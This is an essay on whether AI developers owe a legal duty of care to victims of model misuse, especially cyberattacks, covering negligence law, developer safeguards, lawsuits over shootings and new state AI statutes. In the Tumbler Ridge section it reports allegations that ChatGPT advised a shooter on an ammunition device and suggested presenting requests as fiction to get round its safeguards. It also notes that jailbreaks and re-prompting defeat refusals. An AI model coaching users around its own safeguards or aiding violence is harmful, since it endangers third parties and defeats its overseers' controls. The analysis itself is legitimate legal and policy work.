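# Duties of care for AI developers against malicious use, and their effect on security research

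## What a duty of care is, and why security research looks like an attack

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm to others. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, and doctors owe one to their patients. It is a newer question whether developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, owe one to people harmed by a model's users. The question is especially awkward in computer security because a model that can find a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to attack a system, helps both the owner trying to repair the system and a criminal trying to break in. Abilities that are useful for both defence and attack are called dual use. Blocking too little may expose strangers to harm, but blocking too much takes a tool away from defenders, meaning anyone doing legitimate security work, from a company's incident responder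 to an independent researcher.

### Negligence

In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada, the duty of care belongs mainly to negligence, a branch of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. The open-textbook chapter *Negligence*, from LibreTexts, illustrates the duty with two road accidents. A driver, David, hits a pedestrian, Sarah, and an ambulance sets off to take her to hospital. Kevin, who has neglected his car's faulty brakes for years, fails to stop at an intersection and hits the ambulance. Sarah dies of injuries from the second collision.

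To win a case against Kevin, Sarah's family must establish four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Kevin had a duty to take reasonable care toward other road users, and he breached it by driving a car with brakes he had long neglected. The bad brakes caused the collision that killed Sarah, and her death is the damage. Courts have counted anything from two to five elements, according to the summary on UBC Wiki, and those who prefer five split causation into two questions. The first is the factual question of whether Sarah would have died if Kevin had repaired his brakes. The second is whether her death is closely enough connected to the carelessness for the law to hold someone responsible. The second question matters for David because Sarah would never have been in the ambulance without his carelessness, but a court might still decide that a crash caused by another driver's brakes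 was too remote from anything he did.

A developer sued over third-party misuse, where a user deliberately turns the model against someone else, is closer to David's position than to Kevin's, because another person's act comes between its conduct and the victim's loss. This time, though, the act is deliberate. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing American law. But their example assumes that the safeguards were inadequate and that the attacker could not have built or used the worm without the model, or with a properly safeguarded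 one. A real claimant would have to prove both, and someone whose bank password was stolen may not even know that the thief used AI. The general duty of care protects people's bodies and property, with narrower duties for other injuries, so it covers a worm that wrecks machines more easily than a leak of embarrassing records.

### Courts, legislatures and promises

Judges developed the general duty of care case by case, and it applies by default. It protects even people who have no contract with the developer; van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as owed to everyone a company's activities foreseeably put at risk. But a developer learns exactly what the duty required only after something has gone wrong, and often not even then, because most viable claims settle before judgment and the rest can take years or decades.

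A legislature can instead write a duty into statute. The statute can specify in advance what a developer must do and empower a regulator to fine a company that has not done it, even if no one has been hurt yet. A voluntary commitment, such as a company's promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, is weaker than either. By itself, such a promise usually gives an injured stranger no grounds to sue.

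Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. They often treat breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence, provided that the legislature meant the statute to prevent that sort of harm. So if most developers voluntarily adopt a precaution, a court can judge a developer that didn't by that standard. Unless the legislature has said otherwise, complying with regulations is typically necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one, but they see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards.

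All of these routes depend on what reasonable care looks like in practice, and deciding that requires knowing what legitimate users ask a model to do.

### How defenders work

Much security work begins with looking for vulnerabilities. A researcher reads source code, guesses where the programmer made a mistake, and runs the software to see what happens. Models can now do all of this. Anthropic's researchers placed Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, in an isolated environment with the target's code and asked it to find a flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes how the model formed hypotheses, ran the program, used debugging tools where needed, and wrote a bug report with a proof of concept.

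That last item is where defence begins to resemble attack. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its owner did not permit, and a proof-of-concept exploit does so only to demonstrate that the flaw is real. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws it had reported to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and accepted an exploit as proven only if the model read and wrote a file on the target machine, as an intruder would. Defenders need such demonstrations because they can't easily tell from a list of suspected flaws which ones matter. OpenAI's automated system identified 1,724 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). A maintainer with limited time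 would presumably start with those 948.

In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break into its own systems. The testers look for a way in, gain higher privileges and move from one machine to the next, within limits the client has agreed to. Red teaming is a broader exercise in which the testers imitate a particular adversary and the client finds out whether its staff notice. In a bug bounty, an organisation publishes rules and pays outsiders who follow them and report valid vulnerabilities. Malware analysts take hostile programs apart to learn what they do and how to detect them, so they routinely handle live malicious code.

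Someone who finds a flaw in another party's software normally reports it through coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainer privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing. AI has strained this custom by giving maintainers more reports to sort without giving them more time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one remedy, a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review AI models' findings before maintainers have to deal with them. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because the patch shows them where the flaw was. In November 2026 Google described an AI framework that turned patches into working exploits with no human involved, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers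 used it against real targets. A defender with an unpatched system therefore has good reason to ask quickly whether a newly announced flaw is exploitable on it.

### One request, two users

Suppose a user pastes in some code and types, "Show that this flaw can be exploited." The user may be a tester whom a hospital has hired to attack its booking system. She has a signed agreement that names the system and the dates, and she needs the exploit for her report. Or the user may be a criminal who found the same system on the internet and plans to hold its records to ransom. The request is the same in both cases, and so is the exploit that would fulfil it.

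The two users differ in whether they are authorised. Authorised testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. That permission is set out in a contract or published rules, outside the conversation with the model. In describing the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the legitimacy of activities such as penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expects to block these activities until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

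A tester cannot distinguish herself from a criminal by explaining her purpose, because the criminal can give the same explanation. Checking her identity helps, but authorisation covers only a particular target and period, so a reputable tester with a contract for one hospital has no permission to attack another. Some honest work has no outside owner to give permission. A researcher who attacks a copy of a program on her own laptop harms nobody, but the resulting exploit may work against every unpatched copy in the world. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This is a sensible precaution against an AI agent straying from its target, but a user who lies about what he is allowed to attack will set a false scope.

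Attackers already use defenders' tools as well as their wording. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and attributes incidents in several sectors to software designed for red teaming (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said these attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

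Capability has risen steeply in the meantime. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12; its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave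 the model a head start, so the result does not show that a customer with the public version could break into a well-guarded company. Models have also found and exploited flaws in real software. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the Linux run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws that the system validated and wrote patches for. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built, including one that runs an attacker's code on a Linux machine without the user clicking anything. Early in the same year, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits from several hundred attempts on the Mozilla flaws.

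### Where a developer can act

A developer first decides who gets the model. It can sell to anyone with a payment card, withhold the model, or offer verified access, which means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and work it has checked. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which in testing responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

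A developer can block a request once it arrives, either by training the model to decline it (a refusal) or by using a separate AI system to detect and stop suspect requests or answers (a classifier block). Users can easily confuse the two, but removing one may leave the other in place. OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security guardrails. Axios gives that version's response rate as 2%, barely above the standard version's, which suggests that the model's own refusals accounted for most of the blocking. Both methods judge mainly by the text, so both face the authorisation problem. They stop some legitimate requests (false positives), and some attackers get past them with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.

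Monitoring lets the developer look for patterns across many requests instead of judging each message alone. Two weeks of requests about one client's network looks different from a single night of requests about forty unrelated companies, even if no individual request would stand out. The developer can suspend the second account, or limit how fast any account can use the model, which matters when an automated attack moves faster than a person could. But such measures can also affect researchers. Anthropic conceded that a plan to block suspicious traffic in real time would "create friction for legitimate research", SC Media reported.

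The developer can also watermark the model's outputs by embedding a hidden, machine-detectable pattern that shows a model produced them. Unlike the other measures, a watermark does not stop the exploit from reaching the user; at best it helps an investigator afterwards. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and monitoring among its safeguards for Fable 5, but not watermarks.

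Nearly all of this depends on the model running on machines the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can download it and run it privately. The developer then cannot suspend accounts, inspect traffic or add a watermark from its own servers. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who have the parameters can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers had little need to do this, because the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally, and when it did, they asked again a few times.

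Open-weight models also limit what the developers of closed models can achieve by blocking misuse. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on security tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the larger jumps that closed models had made since April. If they do, a criminal turned away by one developer may only need to wait for a comparable open model. Martin reported that the NCSC already attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or with illegal resellers of access to closed ones. The developer of a closed model can still pursue resellers through their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has to take most of its care before release, when it trains and tests the model and decides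 whether to publish the parameters.

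## Establishing whether a developer owes a duty to victims of misuse

A developer's precautions matter in a negligence suit only if it owed a duty of care to the person harmed. In the United States, judges decide whether that duty existed, often before the claimant has seen the developer's internal records or a jury has heard about its safeguards. A finding of no duty ends the case. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) calls such a finding a blanket judgment that a whole category of claims lies outside negligence. He adds that defendants rarely contest duty, because modern courts start from a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Misuse suits are among the exceptions, because the developer can point to a criminal who did the harm.

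### Creating a risk or failing to prevent one

Negligence law treats people who create a danger more strictly than people who fail to prevent one. A careless driver is liable for the crash, but a passer-by who watches a stranger drown usually has no legal duty to try to rescue them. For similar reasons, according to Choi, courts generally impose no duty to stop other people from doing harm. Exceptions apply where the defendant has custody of the dangerous person or has actively increased the danger. A statute, a special relationship or a voluntary undertaking to look after someone can also create a duty to act.

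Both sides in a misuse case can describe the same events in the way that suits them. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's booking system. The hospital will argue that the developer supplied the exploit, and the developer will argue that it merely failed to stop a customer from committing a crime. The hospital's argument is stronger when the model does more of the work. A model that finds the flaw, writes the exploit and runs it against the hospital's server contributes far more than a search engine would. The developer's argument fits better if the hospital's complaint is that the developer didn't close the account or alert anyone.

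In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the California Supreme Court held that this rule did not apply because the station's own contest had created the risk. A developer has a stronger argument against owing a duty than the station did, because it does not urge its customers to break into anything. But a model may well give a customer personal instructions, which the station never gave any driver.

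A developer that reviews suspicious conversations learns of threats it would otherwise have missed, and a claimant can argue that by taking on this monitoring it accepted a duty to do it properly. Courts usually require more, such as proof that someone relied on the monitoring or that it made things worse. Even so, a rule that penalised developers for what they noticed would encourage them to monitor less. More broadly, Ramakrishnan expects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

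With an open-weight model there is no account to close, so a claimant would have to attack the decision to publish the parameters.

### Foreseeable misuse

A duty normally covers only risks that a reasonable developer could have foreseen. According to Choi, it is enough that the developer should have expected the general kind of harm that occurred, even if not how it came about. The outcome can then depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. No developer could have predicted that a particular customer would shut down a particular dental clinic, but every large developer expects people to use its models to attack computers, which is why OpenAI reserved GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders.

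Canada's Supreme Court took a narrow view of foreseeability in *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018). A teenager stole an unlocked car with the keys inside from a garage and crashed it, badly injuring his passenger. The majority held that the garage owed the passenger no duty because, although it could foresee theft, there was too little evidence that it should have foreseen a thief driving dangerously and hurting someone. After years of ransomware attacks on hospitals, a developer would struggle to argue similarly that it foresaw people finding vulnerabilities with its model but did not foresee a hospital turning patients away.

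Choi expects some courts to hold that developers owe no duty of care to distant victims whom nobody could have identified when the model was released. Other courts would ask whether the harm was too remote from the developer's conduct, a question that judges leave to a jury more often than the question of duty. He thinks a developer's case is stronger if third parties have retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. That would help developers of open-weight models, though perhaps not those who knew how easily users could remove the model's refusals.

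The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, considers the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products) unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not have foreseen. This gives developers much less protection against claims over hacking, because developers test for it before release. An English claimant would still have to overcome the courts' reluctance to make one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing. The courts also look for a close relationship between the parties, which a stranger attacked by an unknown customer will struggle to show. Under Choi's account of American law, the same stranger could at least start from the general obligation not to create unreasonable risks.

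### The user's crime

A developer will also argue that the criminal's own choice breaks the chain of responsibility. It often does, but American courts generally do not accept the crime as an excuse when the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves the front door lock broken, for example, cannot use the burglar's crime as a defense. Choi makes this point about users whose malicious prompts hijack a model, noting that courts have sometimes found attacks by hijackers reasonably foreseeable.

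Courts also seem to consider how dangerous the unsecured object is. California courts have usually excused owners who leave their keys in a car when a thief later runs someone over. But in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the state's Supreme Court held that a contractor should have secured a bulldozer. Some drunken young men had started it, could not stop it, and left it running, damaging property and injuring people. The court thought a bulldozer was both more tempting to meddlers than an ordinary car and more destructive when they misused it. A claimant would presumably compare a model that can take over a company's network to the bulldozer, and the developer would compare it to the car.

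Choi thinks a developer could not defend itself by blaming the model and arguing that nobody could have predicted what it would do. A company that releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible for it, even if the company could not foresee the specific harm. The victim must still prove causation.

### Purely economic loss

For many victims of cyberattacks, the type of loss they suffered is a greater obstacle to establishing a duty than the fact that a criminal caused it. Negligence law readily compensates bodily injury and property damage, along with the resulting lost wages and medical bills. But courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to the claimant's property. Choi gives two reasons: such losses spread so widely that liability could become boundless, and the parties could have divided the risk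 by contract. The second reason has little force here, because a hacker's victim never had the chance to negotiate with the developer of the model the hacker used.

The boundary between physical harm and purely financial loss can look arbitrary. A worm that destroys a factory's controllers causes property damage, and ransomware that delays an operation causes bodily injury if the patient gets worse as a result. But if the same ransomware closes an online shop for a week, the shop has lost only money. Encrypted data is harder to classify, and courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about whether losing the use of data counts as physical damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost when a months-long gas leak drove residents out of the area. An online shop suing a developer in California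 would have to show why its claim should be treated differently.

The rule has exceptions. Choi notes that a minority of courts allow recovery if they can limit it to an identifiable group, that professional malpractice is exempt, and that data breach cases have become a notable exception. In a typical breach case, however, the victims sue the company that held their records, and the developer of the attacker's model was never entrusted with them. Ramakrishnan goes further and wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a person committing serious wrongdoing would. This might cover a model that breaks into a bank and moves the money, but it is harder to apply to one that only wrote code for a human thief to run. Courts have yet to adopt the proposal, so a victim who has lost only money still has the weaker claim.

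### Why negligence, and whose conduct

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the main basis for suing developers, although strict liability would avoid much of this argument about carelessness because the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Negligence is general enough to cover a technology that can serve as a tool, a speaker or an agent. It also takes better account of externalised benefits, which go to people who do not pay for them. Security work produces many of these benefits. For example, when OpenAI's system finds and fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux gains, and most of them pay OpenAI nothing. A developer that had to pay for every harm but could charge for only some of the benefits might withdraw a model that does more good than harm. Negligence allows a court to consider both harms and benefits when it decides how much care was reasonable.

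The best argument for strict liability is that it suits victims who cannot see inside the company. Choi acknowledges that it simplifies compensation and, in theory, forces whoever understands the risk best either to reduce it or to pay for it. It also protects people harmed by even a careful developer's model, since the benefits to Linux users do little to make up for their harm. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harms caused by AI. But Choi points out that the incentive works only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, and that otherwise strict liability is just a penalty. That seems a serious weakness in cases of misuse, because a developer cannot tell a penetration tester from an attacker by reading the request. If it must pay for the harm every attacker causes, it has a reason to refuse testers too.

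Choi focuses on the people who build AI systems. He argues that much AI regulation, like product liability, is based on features of the technology, such as how much computing power went into training it or whether it has a defect. This lets engineers dissociate themselves from the consequences of their decisions. Negligence depends instead on whether the people who designed, tested and maintained the system acted carefully enough. He considers treating them as professionals, like doctors, whom courts judge by the established customs of their field.

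This approach has difficulties. Software engineers have argued for decades over what counts as reasonable practice, as Choi says, and companies could try to avoid responsibility by handing work to outside contractors. Executives, not engineers, make many of the decisions that matter for misuse, such as when to release a model, who may use it and what to do about a dangerous customer. Professional status might overcome the rule on economic loss, but it would help strangers less because professionals owe their duties mainly to clients. Still, a focus on conduct directs attention to who knew what and when, which the parties now dispute in two sets of lawsuits about mass shootings.

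### The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State suits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account the year before for conversations involving gun violence. The company closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and Van Rootselaar opened a second one.

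McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits by families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. The plaintiffs say two OpenAI employees who reviewed Van Rootselaar's account thought the shooter posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership rejected the recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has said the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not notified them. His apology does not establish a legal duty, but the plaintiffs do not need it to show what OpenAI knew, because the company acknowledges closing the account.

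Part of the case concerns what ChatGPT itself did. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites reports in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device. It also reportedly suggested getting round its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction. These allegations could matter more than the phone call OpenAI did not make, because they let the plaintiffs argue that its product increased the danger. OpenAI disputes this account and told the court that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story. The figures need some caution because the same article dates the motion to 7 December, although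 McIntyre had described a motion making the same central argument on 19 November.

The Florida suits allege a different failure. In April 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, allegedly shot two people dead and wounded five more on campus. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to load and fire them. According to News4JAX (2026), she also alleges that it told him how many deaths would usually bring national attention. She argues that the system should have recognised the plan and alerted a human, and that it "failed to connect the dots". She does not claim that anyone at OpenAI read the conversations. A survivor of the shooting filed a federal suit in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus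 attack* (Sutton, 2026).

In its motion responding to Joshi, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing Ikner's plan and no legal obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Tumbler Ridge is the better test of whether knowing about a danger creates a duty to act, because OpenAI can hardly claim the same ignorance about an account that its own staff had reviewed and closed.

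### The psychotherapist rule

The plaintiffs model such a duty on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student at Berkeley told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist had campus police detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists who realise, or should realise by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her or calling the police.

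The court treated the bond between therapist and patient as a special relationship, which made it an exception to the rule that nobody has to control a stranger. Later law kept the exception narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court rejected a claim over a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood and did so soon after his release. A California statute now limits a psychotherapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

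Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI owed a comparable duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist to some users, including Van Rootselaar. McIntyre reports OpenAI's reply that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is true, but it may not be enough, because *Tarasoff* applied an older principle about special relationships, and courts have recognised such relationships outside medicine. OpenAI's better argument may be that there was no named target. The police can be warned without one, but a duty to warn them would be broader than the duty in *Thompson*. It would also apply to a company with hundreds of millions of users and no training in predicting which of them are dangerous.

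A stalking case fits the rule more closely. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges the company knew he was dangerous and neither suspended his access nor warned the people named in his chats. If his chats did name people, OpenAI could at least have known whom to warn.

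### Free speech and Section 230

Even if a duty exists, the First Amendment may limit liability. OpenAI says the amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Joshi has told the Florida court that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do with a book, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended to help criminals, a concession a chatbot developer is unlikely to make. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit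 over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that it is, and let most of the claims continue.

Exploit code is harder to defend as speech than conversation is. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the program performed a function as well as expressing ideas. A working exploit also performs a function, whereas a published explanation of how a vulnerability arises is closer to a book. A court that treated the two alike could endanger ordinary security research.

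Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of material someone else provided, so a person defamed in a forum post usually cannot sue the forum. Joshi anticipates this defence and argues that ChatGPT composes its answers instead of storing other people's. Choi reports substantial doubts that the immunity covers AI output, for much the same reason, and adds that courts have recently narrowed it in cases about product design. A developer whose model wrote an exploit would therefore be unwise to rely on Section 230.

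### What the rulings so far settle

The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI owed these victims a duty. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI first argued that the suits belonged in British Columbia. The plaintiffs want to stay in California, where they say nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked. In the latest reported ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed as a whole. She ordered the release of documents on 8 December with narrow redactions, but conversations about weapons and explosives will be withheld for now. According to The Canadian Press, she described ChatGPT's responses to a self-identified minor with mental health problems as a central issue in the cases. This suggests that she sees the cases as about more than a failure to call the police. She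 also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT.

In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the suit while similar ones went through the state courts. According to the Daily Journal, he observed that liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether a duty existed.

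### From shootings to cyberattacks

A ruling that ChatGPT's advice to a killer created a risk would help victims of cyberattacks, because they could argue that a model that wrote an exploit also created one. They would gain very little from a ruling based on ChatGPT's resemblance to a therapist, because a criminal who pays for a model to attack networks is not confiding in it, and *Tarasoff* is about physical violence. Under either ruling, most victims who lost money or data would still have to overcome the economic loss rule.

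A hacking victim might have a stronger case than a shooting victim because the developer can often tell whom to warn. If it catches a model attacking a company's network, it can often see the company's name or internet address, and it does not have to guess whether a troubled customer's threats are serious. But a developer cannot treat every suspicious session as an attack, because penetration testers plan break-ins as part of their job, while few people have an innocent reason to plan a school shooting. If the courts required developers to report flagged accounts, the police might question testers whom a hospital had hired to test its own network. A narrower duty to warn the apparent target would do less damage, since a client who had hired the testers could confirm it.

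As of early December 2026, no victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have sued the model's developer in a reported case. This is weak evidence of how such a suit would fare, because many victims never find out what tools the attacker used, and those who do may find it easier to sue the company that failed to secure their data. Legislators could reduce how much victims have to argue about duty. Florida's attorney general is seeking a law that would require companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes to pay heavy fines and to pay victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

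## Reading what current statutes and voluntary commitments ask for

Courts have not settled how much care AI developers owe, but a legislature could do so by statute. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of "critical harm". The term included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and as less strict than SB 1047. SB 53 and the later New York and Illinois acts require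 large developers to make plans, publish them and report disasters, but largely let developers decide how much care to take.

### Who the laws cover and what they penalise

| Law | Developers covered | Harm threshold | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
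| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Same computing threshold; one duty depends on revenue | As in California | 1 October 2026 | $1,000 per violation |
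| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Those whose general-purpose models exceed 10^25 operations, or whose models the European Commission designates | No fixed number | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, and uses outside assessors. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The act does not mention refusals, classifier blocks, account monitoring or rate limits, so a developer can comply with any mixture of them.

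However, a developer that fails to follow its published framework commits a violation. A company that promises to block requests for working exploits must block them, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise little, and makes a restriction awkward to remove once promised.

The reporting duty in SB 53 is narrow. The act requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Suppose a developer discovers that a customer has used its model to break into forty companies and hold their data to ransom. The developer would not have to report this under the act unless the harm passed the casualty threshold or the billion-dollar damage threshold. The act also does not require the developer to warn the companies. A single piece of malware can pass the damage threshold. The White House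 estimated that the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage. Destroyed data, which has caused trouble in insurance cases, would probably count towards the billion dollars because the act includes intangible property.

New York used nearly the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make further rules. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. Those changes removed the ban on release.

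Illinois added an annual audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first state requirement for independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, see the unredacted documents, and describe any material departure from the act's requirements. An auditor would have to report a developer that answered requests its framework said it would block, but not one that blocked too many penetration testers, unless the framework had promised them access. A developer that wants its auditor to check for both kinds of failure can promise that access in its framework.

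Connecticut's law is much weaker. The frontier section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027. The section does not require a safety framework, although disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a survey by a group that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, lists Connecticut among the states that require one. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) and Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) both describe the section as whistleblower protection.

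In California, New York and Illinois, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

### What the state laws do for victims

None of these frontier provisions gives a hacked hospital a new right to sue. The attorney general enforces them in all four states, and the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private claims. But under the California, New York and Illinois acts, the new duties are in addition to any others, so a victim can still bring a negligence claim.

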